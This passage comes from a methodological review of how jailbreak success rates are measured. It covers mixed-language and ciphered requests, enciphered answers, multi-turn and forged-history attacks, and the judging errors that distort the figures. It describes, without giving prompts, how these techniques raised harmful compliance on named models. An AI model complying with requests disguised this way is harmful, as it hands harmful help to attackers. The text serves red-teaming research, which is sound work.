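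Other studies mix languages without controlling which part of the request changes. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) used a model to combine up to ten languages word by word. The attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 13.65% in English to 26.03% with mixed languages, while GPT-4o's comprehension rate fell from 89.05% to 67.22%. The success rate rose further with the number of languages. *Multilingual Blending* (2024) also found weaker safety with mixed languages, in models that could still understand the requests.

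Estimates of the effect vary widely. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) reported a rise from 9.46% to 69.08% on one small open model. By contrast, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of the component experiment, found almost no increase after translating noun phrases within 370 English requests into Chinese. The share of unsafe answers stayed within 1.1 points of its plaintext level on four of five models and fell from 14.9% to 6.5% on the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study's program picked phrases by grammar, so it could translate harmful words in one request and incidental words in the next.

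Partial translation can also make a request easier to understand than full translation. *TukaBench* (2026), which tests models in African languages, found fewer off-target answers when prompts kept some English. Attack success rose for some combinations of model and language but stayed level or fell for others. A model that understands a request may either answer or refuse it.

### Ciphers and paraphrase

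No comparable experiment seems to exist for ciphers or paraphrase. In such an experiment, a tester would transform the instruction but not the operation, then do the opposite on the same requests.

Cipher studies have instead varied how many letters change. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) taught models an invented alphabet from examples and called the number of changed letters its "dispersion", from 0 (plaintext) to 26 (every letter). *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested six dispersion levels on three small open models, with one to ten teaching examples. On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was 12% to 23% when eight letters changed, but at most 2% when 13 or more changed and the model was given at least two examples.

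The highest rate on Mistral-7B, 81%, came from a version in which no letters changed, so it measures the effect of the template rather than the cipher. The experiment also can't show which part of the request matters, because changing a letter such as "e" affects almost every word.

A test that enciphers only part of a request would also have to check whether the model understood it. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), writing requests in leetspeak or encoding them nearly eliminated harmful answers from five models but sharply increased misunderstandings. If enciphering the operation produced fewer harmful answers than enciphering the instruction, the model might have been unable to read the operation. PyRIT's span marks would make the comparison easy to set up. ROT13 preserves length, so a tester could avoid the imbalance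 in the translation experiment by choosing requests whose two parts have the same number of letters.

The earlier study by Zhou and colleagues tested paraphrase only on whole requests. The rate of unsafe answers stayed within two percentage points of the plaintext rate on four models and fell from 18.9% to 13.8% on DeepSeek-V3. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful requests that contain alarming words with harmful requests that don't. One model refused 66% of the first group and 59% of the second, while another refused all of both. The two groups contained different requests, so the seven-point gap may partly reflect what was requested rather than how it was worded. A test that paraphrases the operation would also have to avoid softening the request, as replacing "steal" with "pilfer" does.

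## What changes when the answer must be transformed too?

Testers can also ask the model to write its answer in a cipher or another language. This can make refusals less likely, but it also makes the answer harder to write, and the two effects can cancel out in the attack success rate. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) sent disguised harmful requests to eight models and asked for some of the answers in a Caesar cipher. Requests sent in a single message succeeded about as often with enciphered answers (20.2%) as with plain ones (21.7%). Among the requests that the models understood, the rates were 38.6% and 22.9%, respectively.

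### One message or several, plain or enciphered

Gibbs and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench and disguised each one by swapping its important words for harmless ones. The prompt listed the swaps so that the model could reverse them. In their harmless example, "write an academic paper" becomes "build an interesting birdhouse". They tested eight models, all now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, three sizes of Claude 3 and two of Llama 3. Single-message prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time with random replacement words and 20.4% with words that a model had picked to keep the sentence natural.

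Each prompt had two versions. One put everything in a single message, and the other split the same text across several messages, with the model replying after each. In the multi-message version, only the last message included the instruction to answer in the cipher, so the final answer was transformed but the earlier assistant messages in the history were in plain English.

Gibbs and colleagues labeled 382 observations by hand, each covering one prompt and one model in both versions. After decoding any enciphered answers, they recorded whether the model had understood the question and whether it had given a harmful answer. They then excluded answers whose harmfulness was ambiguous.

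Every request was transformed, because plaintext requests had almost never worked in early trials. The experiment therefore compares transforming only the request with transforming both the request and the answer. It doesn't test transforming only the answer.

| Messages | Answer asked for | Success rate, all requests | Success rate, understood requests | Implied comprehension rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
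| One | Plain English | 21.7% | 22.9% | 95% |
| One | Caesar cipher | 20.2% | 38.6% | 52% |
| Several | Plain English | 24.5% | 26.7% | 92% |
| Several | Caesar cipher | 23.7% | 54.1% | 44% |

The last column follows from a simple relationship:

attack success rate = comprehension rate × success rate among understood requests

If the model understood every request that it answered harmfully, the comprehension rate is the overall success rate divided by the success rate among understood requests. For single messages, that gives 20.2 ÷ 38.6, or about 52%, with an enciphered answer and 21.7 ÷ 22.9, or about 95%, with a plain one. If some successes came from requests that the labelers didn't count as understood, the true rates are lower.

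Asking for an enciphered answer in a single message multiplied comprehension by about 0.55 and success among understood requests by about 1.69. The product is 0.93, so the overall success rate hardly changed. A tester who looked only at that rate would conclude that enciphering the answer makes no difference.

Gibbs and colleagues suggest that the models have abilities that safety training does not yet cover, an explanation known as mismatched generalization. They expect enciphered answers to become a bigger problem as models get better at writing them.

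### Single and multiple messages

Splitting the prompt across several messages raised the success rate slightly, from 21.0% to 24.1%, averaged over both kinds of answer. Among requests the model understood, the rate was 28.7% for prompts sent in one message and 36.1% for prompts split across several.

These averages hide differences between individual prompts. Of the prompts that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one version, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, by contrast, every prompt that worked over several messages also worked as a single message, and a third of the successful prompts worked only as a single message.

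These percentages may be based on very small numbers. The Claude figures are consistent with as few as 12 successful prompts, of which five worked only over several messages and one worked only as a single message. Gibbs and colleagues also ran each prompt only once. A model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, so some prompts that seemed to work in only one version might have worked in both if they had been run again.

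### The problem with counting only understood requests

Asking for an enciphered answer changes which requests count as understood, so the rates for understood requests may not reliably remove the effect of the model's poor cipher skills. About 95% of the single-message requests remain in the calculation when the answer is plain, but only about 52% remain when it is enciphered, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

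Suppose a test sends the same number of requests to two models. Model A gives harmful answers to 40% of them and can write the cipher. Model B gives harmful answers to 5% and can't write the cipher. The overall success rate is 22.5% with plain answers but 20% with enciphered answers, because only Model A's are readable. If the labelers exclude Model B's unreadable answers as "not understood", the success rate among understood requests is 40%.

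These invented rates are close to the real ones for single messages (21.7%, 20.2% and 38.6%), yet neither model became more likely to comply. The models in the experiment differed widely in comprehension, from 25.0% for GPT-3.5 to 93.5% for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on single messages. Breaking down success by model and type of answer would show how much of the increase comes from the mix of models.

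Gibbs and colleagues also counted every refusal as "understood" and every unreadable answer as "not understood". Their success rate among understood requests therefore excludes answers in which a model understood the request and tried to comply but garbled the cipher, while it includes plain-English refusals of the same request. This would make the rate too low, whereas the mix of models could make it too high.

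The drop in comprehension to 52% also probably comes mostly from difficulty writing the cipher rather than reading the requests. The requests had the same kind of disguise whether the answer was plain or enciphered, and the models apparently understood about 95% of them when they could answer in English.

If the models had been able to write readable answers to all the requests, the success rate could have been anywhere from about 20%, if they refused all of the excluded 48%, to about 68%, if they complied with all of them. For plain answers, the range is 22% to 27%. The data therefore fit both a large increase in compliance and no increase.

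One way around this is to measure comprehension without using the harmful answers. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) first tested how well models could decrypt harmless texts, then limited its safety analysis to four of the easier ciphers. This avoids dropping individual requests because of how the model answered them. But it tests only reading, and a model that can read a cipher may be unable to answer in it.

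### Why writing in code is harder than reading it

When a model decodes a message, it produces ordinary English, so knowing which words usually follow each other helps. That knowledge is little help when the model has to produce strings like "Ubj qb V onxr gurz?" to encode a message. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that models trained to predict the next word are more accurate when the correct output is likely text, even if the task has only one right answer. They also found that the likelihood of the output affects accuracy more than that of the input.

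Their tests of GPT-4 fit this explanation. It decoded ROT13, a simple cipher, correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely sequence of words. When it had to encode text in ROT13, it was right for 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones. For likely sentences, GPT-4 was therefore less than half as accurate at encoding as at decoding.

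A model's reading errors also look different from its writing errors. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each letter shifted by 12 places. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13 places (ROT13), which is far more common online. A model that misreads a request can therefore write a fluent answer to a different question. Labelers are more likely to notice writing errors, which tend to produce nonsense.

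By 2025, some models could decrypt simple ciphers almost perfectly. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 scored 0.99 out of 1 for decrypting Caesar ciphers, GPT-4o 0.90 and GPT-4o mini 0.58.

There is less evidence about how well models write in cipher than about how well they read it. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o decoded a Caesar cipher correctly after listing how each letter changed. When it had to encode a text, it skipped this step and got the answer wrong. This is only one example, but it suggests that an instruction to reply only in cipher causes trouble because the model can't write out its working in the answer. A model that reasons before answering may be able to draft the text in English first.

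Telling the model a cipher's rules may not be enough either. *Rashid* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Guo and colleagues that models given the rules of simple shift ciphers still couldn't reliably reason in enciphered text.

Models have improved a lot since most of these tests, so the old accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a current model will perform. Testers can measure how well the target model decodes and encodes by having it do both with harmless text.

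A test shouldn't require perfect spelling, because an answer with a few wrong letters can still be useful to an attacker. Gibbs and colleagues counted at least one answer as harmful even though it contained several garbled words after decoding. A test that accepts only exact matches would underestimate how often a model can answer in cipher.

A cipher that lengthens the answer can also make a model look safer than it is. Bacon's cipher replaces each letter with five characters, and *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* reports that it increased the number of tokens 7.93 times. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a model answering in Bacon's cipher would have room for only about 500 tokens of plain text, so the limit could cut off a harmful answer before it became useful.

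### Mixing languages in the request and the answer

Most models can write in other languages more easily than in ciphers. Because they usually answer in the language of the request, a tester has to set the languages of the request and the answer separately to find out which one matters.

*Multilingual Blending* tested this with 120 harmful questions and three mixtures of four languages each. The researchers translated the questions word by word into a mixture and told the models which kind of answer to write. They then translated the answers into English and used Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, to decide which were unsafe. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of unsafe answers across the three mixtures.

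| Request | Answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1.7% | 0% |
| English | Mixed languages | 21.0–24.6% | 0% |
| Mixed languages | English | 33.7–39.0% | 10.0–16.0% |
| Mixed languages | Mixed languages | 49.5–57.5% | 27.1–31.1% |

On GPT-3.5, mixing the request and mixing the answer had roughly additive effects. Asking for a mixed answer raised the rate by 19 to 23 percentage points when the request was in English, and by 16 to 18 points when it was already mixed. On GPT-4o, asking for a mixed answer made no difference for English requests but added 14 to 21 points for mixed ones. *Multilingual Blending* plausibly attributes this to GPT-4o detecting the harm in English requests and refusing immediately, so that the required form of the answer had no effect.

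GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in the earlier Base64 tests. On both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a test that transformed only the answer would have found little or no weakness, even though transforming the answer had a large effect when the request was also disguised.

The exact rates may be somewhat unreliable because Perspective API scores how toxic a text is. Calmly worded harmful instructions may get a low score, and an insulting answer with no useful information may get a high one.

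Models can also ignore the instruction to transform their answers. *Multilingual Blending* found that Llama 3 8B answered only in English, even when told to mix languages. The model's unsafe rates of 11.8% to 14.2% therefore reflect mixing languages only in the request. A tester who didn't check the language of the answers would have attributed those rates to mixing languages in both the request and the answer.

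### Two studies of answer language that seem to disagree

An early study found that changing only the answer's language had little effect. Puttaparthi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries*, asked ChatGPT 30 harmful questions in 121 languages, 3,630 in total. It refused 1,681 of them. They then repeated the refused questions and told ChatGPT to answer in a different, randomly chosen language. It gave harmful answers to only 27, or 1.6%.

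ChatGPT also misunderstood, or gave an unusable answer to, 36.7% of the repeated questions. Leaving those out raises the success rate only to about 2.5%, so they don't explain why the rate was so low.

The choice of questions is a more likely reason. Puttaparthi and colleagues tested only questions that ChatGPT had refused, leaving out the 184 it had already answered harmfully and the 1,338 it had misunderstood or answered unusably. Some of the misunderstood questions might have produced harmful answers if ChatGPT could have replied in a language it knew better. The 1.6% is the share of refusals that turned into harmful answers, so it isn't comparable with an attack success rate for a full set of questions. They also didn't ask ChatGPT the same questions again without a language instruction as a control, so some of the 27 harmful answers may have been due to chance.

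In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They sent models harmful requests in Punjabi, reworded to sound persuasive. Adding an instruction to answer in English raised the attack success rate from 68.89% to 82.22%. They conclude that models may seem safer in languages with little training data partly because they are worse at writing those languages.

This part of the study used a small sample of requests, all about illegal activity. There were apparently 30 questions, each written in six persuasive styles, for a total of 180 prompts. If so, successes rose from 124 to 148. The increase ranged from 3.3 percentage points for two of the styles, which is a difference of one prompt, to 23.3 points for another. The success rates without the English instruction exactly match those of Gemma3-4B elsewhere in the study, so the experiment probably used only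 that small model.

Gemma3-4B's results for English requests support the explanation that its poor Punjabi held it back. With the English versions of the same prompts, its average success rate for illegal activity was 88.9%. If this is the model in the experiment, asking for an English answer to a Punjabi request closed two-thirds of the gap between the Punjabi and English success rates.

A judge that was worse at detecting harm in Punjabi could also produce this pattern, but the judge didn't undercount successful jailbreaks overall in a sample of 100 Punjabi answers from several models. It counted 72, while people who checked the same answers counted 68.

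The models also didn't always answer in the language of the request. Mondal and colleagues give an example of a model answering a Punjabi request in Telugu. The comparison is therefore between answers in English and answers in whatever language the model would otherwise have used.

The two studies changed the answer's language in opposite directions. Puttaparthi and colleagues picked from 121 languages, many of which ChatGPT wrote poorly, while Mondal and colleagues always asked for English. One study also started only with questions the model had refused, while the other started with a set on which jailbreaks already succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Their results can both be right, and neither gives a general estimate of how much the language of an answer matters.

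### A matched comparison on newer models

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave models harmful requests in English, each with a link to a web page that could help with the request. If the model opened the page, it received a version translated into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. The researchers then compared answers in English with answers in the page's language, keeping the request and the page the same.

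On four proprietary models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1), the share of harmful answers was 50.3% in English and 57.4% in the page's language. Most of the increase came from Chinese and Hindi. The rates are high partly because the pages contained harmful help, so they don't predict how often these models would comply in an ordinary chat. The 7.1-point difference is more useful because it shows that moving the answer out of English can increase harm when a model writes the other language well.

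Nawal and colleagues also dealt with a selection problem like the one in the cipher experiment. The model received the language instruction before deciding whether to open the page, so the instruction could affect which requests led it to do so. They therefore calculated these figures using only requests for which the model opened the page under both instructions. A study of enciphered answers could similarly keep only the requests that a model understood both when answering plainly and when answering in cipher. The result would apply only to those requests, but the cipher would no longer affect which requests were compared.

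In smaller models, language problems can easily be mistaken for refusals. Nawal and colleagues had four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answer in Chinese or Hindi, then used automated checks to classify the answers that the main judge had labeled as not harmful. Only 40.0% of these were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of difficulty with the language or wrote something generic, mistaken or incoherent. Counting every harmless answer as a refusal would have given two and a half times the real number of refusals.

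## Does it matter whether earlier turns are transformed?

Transforming earlier turns probably matters, but no published experiment appears to hold a conversation fixed and compare transforming only the user's turns with transforming the assistant's replies as well. In the closest controlled test, Zhou and colleagues moved a translation between two parts of a single request. The evidence below is therefore indirect. It comes from plaintext conversations, which show how much earlier turns affect an answer, and from translated conversations in which the models wrote their own replies.

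### What the model sees

| What the tester transforms | What the model can read directly | Pattern in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Current user turn | All earlier questions and replies | A plain conversation that ends with a coded message |
| All user turns | The assistant's replies | Coded questions with plain answers |
| Whole history and current turn | Only the template and any system message | Coded questions with coded answers |

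Each step down the table leaves less plaintext that could reveal a harmful subject, but it gives the model more encoded text to misread. Suppose a model decodes each message correctly 90% of the time and needs every message to understand the request. In a conversation with three user turns and two replies, it would understand 90% of requests when only the current turn is encoded, 73% when all the user turns are, and 59% when all five messages are. The attack success rate could fall from row to row because of these errors alone.

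Coding the user turns but not the replies may also lead the model to copy the replies and answer in English, even if the template asks for a coded answer. A tester who doesn't check the final answers may therefore compare plain answers from this setup with coded answers from a fully coded history.

Research on ordinary conversations makes it plausible that transforming earlier turns matters. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that models carry errors and stylistic habits from their earlier replies into later ones. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that switching languages between turns often makes models lose track of what earlier words refer to, or answer in the wrong language. Neither paper tested ciphers.

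Models can often respond adequately without seeing their earlier replies. When Huang and colleagues replaced those replies with a placeholder and kept the user's messages, answer quality fell only modestly, and 36.4% of the later user messages needed no conversation history. A model that can't read coded replies may therefore still understand the current request, though this is less likely in a jailbreak conversation whose later messages build on the assistant's earlier replies.

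### Where the earlier replies come from

The caller supplies the history at each turn, so the replies in it don't have to be the ones the model wrote. A test can use live, rewritten or invented replies, and the choice affects what a comparison of placements measures.

With live replies, the target model answers each message and the software adds that answer to the conversation history, so the replies depend on the transform. A model may misread a coded first question, refuse it or ask what it means, even though it would have answered the same question in plaintext. By the third turn, the coded and plain conversations may be about different things, and the tester then can't attribute a difference in the final answer to the coding alone.

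A test tool can instead rewrite each live reply before returning it, for example by encoding it in ROT13. The meaning stays the same, but the model's earlier turns then contain flawless ROT13 that it may have been unable to write itself, as GPT-4 often was in tests by McCoy and colleagues. With these examples in its history, the model could write encoded replies better than it would in a real conversation.

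If the tester writes the assistant's replies, which only some real attackers can do, the content can be the same whichever parts of the conversation are in code. But the model might never have given those replies. A history in which the assistant already appears to have helped may make the model more likely to comply, whether or not that history is in code. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites work by Duan and Qian (2025) in which forged assistant messages bypassed safety training. A tester who gets a high success rate with invented replies in code needs to try the same replies in plaintext before attributing the success to the code.

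The source of the replies also affects whether the history contains refusals. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) ran five-turn conversations with six models. About 29% of the conversations began with a refusal, and 6.64% of those led to a harmful answer, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. The requests that models refused immediately may have been harder to get answered anyway, so this doesn't prove that the refusal itself made a difference.

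*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Inserting a refusal among the earlier replies consistently reduced compliance with the same final request. A test that transforms only user turns would leave such a refusal readable, while transforming the whole history would encode it, and the model might not recognize it. A test with invented, cooperative replies would miss this difference between the placements.

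### How much the history matters in plaintext

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) sent seven models 1,500 conversations, each with five user messages that built up to a harmful request. They also sent the final message on its own. The table shows the attack success rates for four of the models.

| Model | Illegal activities, final message only | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, final message only | Offensive content, with history |
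|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The history raised GPT-4o Mini's rate for illegal activities by almost 33 percentage points and had practically no effect on Gemini. On GPT-5 Mini, it made harmful answers more common for one type of request and less common for the other, so the average across the two types rose by only 0.95 points.

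These conversations were all in plaintext, but the results suggest how a coded history could mislead a tester. If GPT-4o Mini couldn't read the earlier turns, its rate for illegal activities might fall from 33.5% toward 0.7%. That would look like caution about coded conversations, when the model had only lost the context that made the attack work.

Losing context can also make a model less cautious. *DailySafe* (2026) tests whether models notice everyday hazards over several turns. In 60 pairs of conversations, the researchers edited one earlier user message and kept the final request, the images and the assistant's replies the same. In one pair, a garage has 2.10 meters of clearance, and the user's vehicle is 2.26 meters tall in one conversation and 2.00 meters in the other.

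The four models, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, usually intervened when the danger was present. When the edited message removed it, they went ahead instead in 70% to 83% of those cases. Current models therefore use safety information from a single earlier message. If a transform made the vehicle's height unreadable, a model might miss the danger. This wasn't a jailbreak test, but its design would suit one because only one message differs between the two versions.

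*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also reports results that the last user message doesn't explain. After 30 to 40 messages, at least half of the simulated user's messages were safe for much of the rest of the conversation, but the assistant's replies stayed less safe. The history still contained both the earlier requests and the earlier harmful replies, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

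### How many earlier messages an attack needs

In a long jailbreak conversation, the attacker may have needed some messages to find an approach but not to elicit the harmful answer. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured this by deleting the oldest user messages and replaying the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, with the model writing new replies each time.

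They define the effective horizon as the smallest number of final user messages that reaches about the same attack score as the original conversation. Dividing it by the original number of user messages gives a ratio that allows comparison across lengths:

effective-horizon ratio = effective horizon ÷ number of user messages

If the last two messages of a five-message attack are enough, the effective horizon is 2 and the ratio is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the replay succeeded only with every message. Across 111 successful five-turn conversations with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the mean ratio was 0.51, or about 2.6 messages out of five.

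The final message was often not enough by itself. In successful two-turn conversations, the mean ratios for two attack methods were 0.73 and 0.68. Each conversation can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the final message alone was enough in about 54% of conversations for the first method and 64% for the second.

Wei, Lee and Erichson deleted plaintext messages, whereas obfuscating a message leaves it in place in a form that the model may or may not be able to read. Their result suggests that it may often do little harm to an attack if the model can't decode the oldest messages, but that it would matter more if the model couldn't decode the last two or three. But even an encoded message that the attack doesn't need could affect the model, for instance by giving it practice at reading the cipher.

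Because the model wrote new replies, the ratio also can't show whether the original replies mattered. It measures how much of the user's side an attack needs, but it doesn't measure the effect of encoding the assistant's side or keeping it in plaintext. The estimates depend on the judge too, and Wei, Lee and Erichson suggest repeating the replays to make the estimates more robust.

### How history changes the model's internal representation

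Earlier turns may matter partly because they change how a model represents its own answer. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied five conversations that had gradually led a model to a harmful answer. They kept the final answer fixed, varied how many of the earlier exchanges came before it, and examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token.

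A classifier labeled the activations for each token of the answer as harmful or benign. It was at least 99.7% accurate on the single-message exchanges used to develop it. As the researchers included more of the conversation history, the classifier labeled less of the same answer as harmful. Adding one earlier exchange usually caused the sharpest drop. The pattern appeared in both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version with extra training to block harmful answers.

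Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single user message, without the markers that identify assistant turns, and got nearly identical results. The models seem to have responded to the text of the replies regardless of who had supposedly written them. This is some reassurance for testers whose tools join the history into one message, as PyRIT sometimes does.

They also prevented the model from using its earlier replies when it processed the final answer. In some conversations, the classifier then labeled more of the answer as harmful. In others, this change made little difference, perhaps because the user's messages had more influence. Putting the replies into an unreadable code might have similarly mixed effects, so a tester would need many conversations to estimate the average effect.

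The classifier may have detected something other than harmfulness, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. It learned from single messages, which differ from long conversations in many ways. A coded conversation would differ even more, so a low harmfulness score wouldn't prove that the model represented the answer as benign. The experiment also used answers that already existed, so it didn't measure how likely the model was to write them.

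### Separating extra turns from translation

Singhania and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how extra turns and translation combine. In their tests, one model wrote each user message in English, a program translated it, and the target model replied in the language of the conversation. The program then translated the reply into English so that the first model could write the next message. The table gives the average attack success rates for four of the target models.

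| Language | After the first turn | By the fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

Using Japanese raised the rate by 13 percentage points at the first turn, and continuing to the fifth turn in English raised it by 15. Five turns in Japanese produced a rate of 62%. That is higher than the 49% expected if the two effects added, and closer to the roughly 58% expected if the relative increases multiplied. A tester who compared only the first English turn with the full Japanese conversation would find a gap of 41 points and could easily attribute all of it to translation.

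The fifth-turn rate counts a conversation as a success if any reply up to that point was harmful, so it cannot fall as the conversation continues. Some of the increase may come from extra chances to get a harmful answer, not from the influence of earlier turns. *MT-JailBench* (2026) addresses a related problem, that an attack method can look stronger simply because it gets more attempts, by fixing the number of turns, retries and strategies when it compares methods.

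The experiment can't separate the effect of the user's messages from that of the assistant's replies either, because both were in Japanese. The conversations also diverged, since each new message depended on the model's last reply. In the study by Gibbs and colleagues, where the earlier replies stayed in English, splitting a disguised prompt across several messages raised success by only about three points. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to the language of the replies.

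*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), a study of guard models, which check the actions of AI agents, has a cleaner design. It changes the language of the user's request and keeps the agent's actions and the rest of the record fixed. It also includes English paraphrases, to check that a difference in results comes from the language and not from the new wording.

### Low-resource languages in 2026

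In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They translated the user's messages with Google Translate and let the models reply live, so both sides of a conversation could be in the target language.

Single messages rarely drew harmful answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave them more than 10% of the time in any language, with 13.0% in Kiswahili and 17.4% in isiZulu. Multi-turn conversations drew harmful answers far more often. The table gives their average rates, first with a fixed script of machine-translated messages and then with people who adapted their messages to the model's replies.

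| Language | Fixed script | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% |
| Kiswahili | 62.34% | 63.33% |
| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% |
| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% |

The difference in success rate between single messages and conversations doesn't isolate the effect of more turns. The single-turn test used 47 requests from one collection, and the multi-turn test used 55 conversations from another. Those conversations had all already succeeded as jailbreaks, so a high success rate was likely.

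This selection may also explain why translation seemed to have opposite effects in the two tests. English had the lowest rate on every model for single messages but the highest average for scripted conversations. If models refuse a request in English, the rate has plenty of room to rise when the request is translated, but a conversation that people chose because it worked in English is more likely to stop working. The results therefore don't show that translating earlier turns makes models safer.

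Marx and Dunaiski attribute the low rates for isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor translation. The models gave more unrelated or nonsensical answers in those languages, which supports this. They also point out that human testers raised the rates by 12 to 13 percentage points, but this is weak evidence about translation quality. Human testers also raised the English rate by 15 points, where there was nothing to translate. The testers could change their approach during the conversation, and they tested only three of the seven models.

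The decline since 2023 is probably smaller than it looks. Marx and Dunaiski compare their single-turn results with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for Swahili on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But without a jailbreak template, that model averaged 14.92% across three low-resource languages, including Swahili. No single language could have exceeded about 45% at that average, so the 83.49% must come from tests that added a template, whereas Marx and Dunaiski used translation alone. A fairer comparison is between 14.92% in 2023 and rates below 10% on six of the seven newer models, although the two studies used different sets of requests.

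Another well-known result, from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), needs similar care. Translating requests into low-resource languages raised the success rate from under 1% to 79%, a result cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The 79% combines attempts in several languages and counts a request as successful if any attempt worked. Marx and Dunaiski scored each language separately, so each request had only one chance to succeed.

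## How does scoring change the measured success rate?

The scoring method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into low-resource languages, sent them to three small open models and translated the answers back into English. The measured success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a judge model also checked whether the answers were specific and convincing.

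Scoring matters especially when comparing placements, because the placement affects the form of the answer. The same judge can therefore score two placements differently even if the target complies equally often with both.

### What reaches the judge

A judge must be able to read both the request and the answer. The tester already has the plaintext request and can give it to the judge even if the target received an obfuscated version. If the request is "How do I bake them?", the judge also needs the earlier turns in plaintext, or a version of the request that mentions apples. The answer is harder to handle because the tester doesn't know in advance what form it will take.

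| What the tester transforms | Form the answer may take | Step before judging | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the request or the current user turn, in a cipher | Probably plain English | Give the judge the plaintext request | The judge can't tell what the user asked for |
| All user turns, in a cipher | English, code or a mixture | Decode only the coded parts | The decoder scrambles the English parts |
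| Whole history and current turn, in a cipher | Probably code more often, since the earlier replies are in code | Decode only the coded parts | The judge receives text it can't read |
| Requested answer, in a cipher | Code if the model complies, perhaps English if it refuses | Decode only the coded parts | The decoder scrambles refusals |
| User turns, by translation | The language of the request, or English | Judge the original or translate it | The translation changes the meaning |

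A decoder that runs on every answer can turn a refusal into an apparent success. If the target replies "I can't help with that" in English, a ROT13 decoder produces "V pna'g uryc jvgu gung", and a scoring program that searches for refusal phrases won't find one. Testers can avoid this by checking whether an answer is already in English and saving both the raw and decoded versions.

Skipping the decoder causes the opposite error, counting successful attacks as failures. HarmBench's standard instructions for judges, as reproduced in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), require an answer to be in English or easy for English speakers to identify as harmful. A judge that follows them would reject a harmful answer in Base64, even if the judge could read Base64. Another judge might decode the answer itself, and the score would then depend on how well it decodes Base64.

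Some disguised answers make sense only when read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks in which the model replaces sensitive terms with harmless ones. A judge given only the answer may miss the harm, so it needs the conversation too. But it may then count harmful words in the request against an answer that adds nothing to them.

### How judge errors change the rate

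A judge's false-negative rate is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmless. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. The true rate is the share of answers that are actually harmful, which in practice usually means the share that human labelers call harmful.

The observed rate adds the harmful answers that the judge catches to the other answers that it wrongly flags:

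observed rate = (1 − false-negative rate) × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests, whether it answers in plain English or in code. The table shows what a judge might report for 1,000 answers of each kind. The error rates are invented.

| | Plain answers | Coded answers, not decoded |
|---|---|---|
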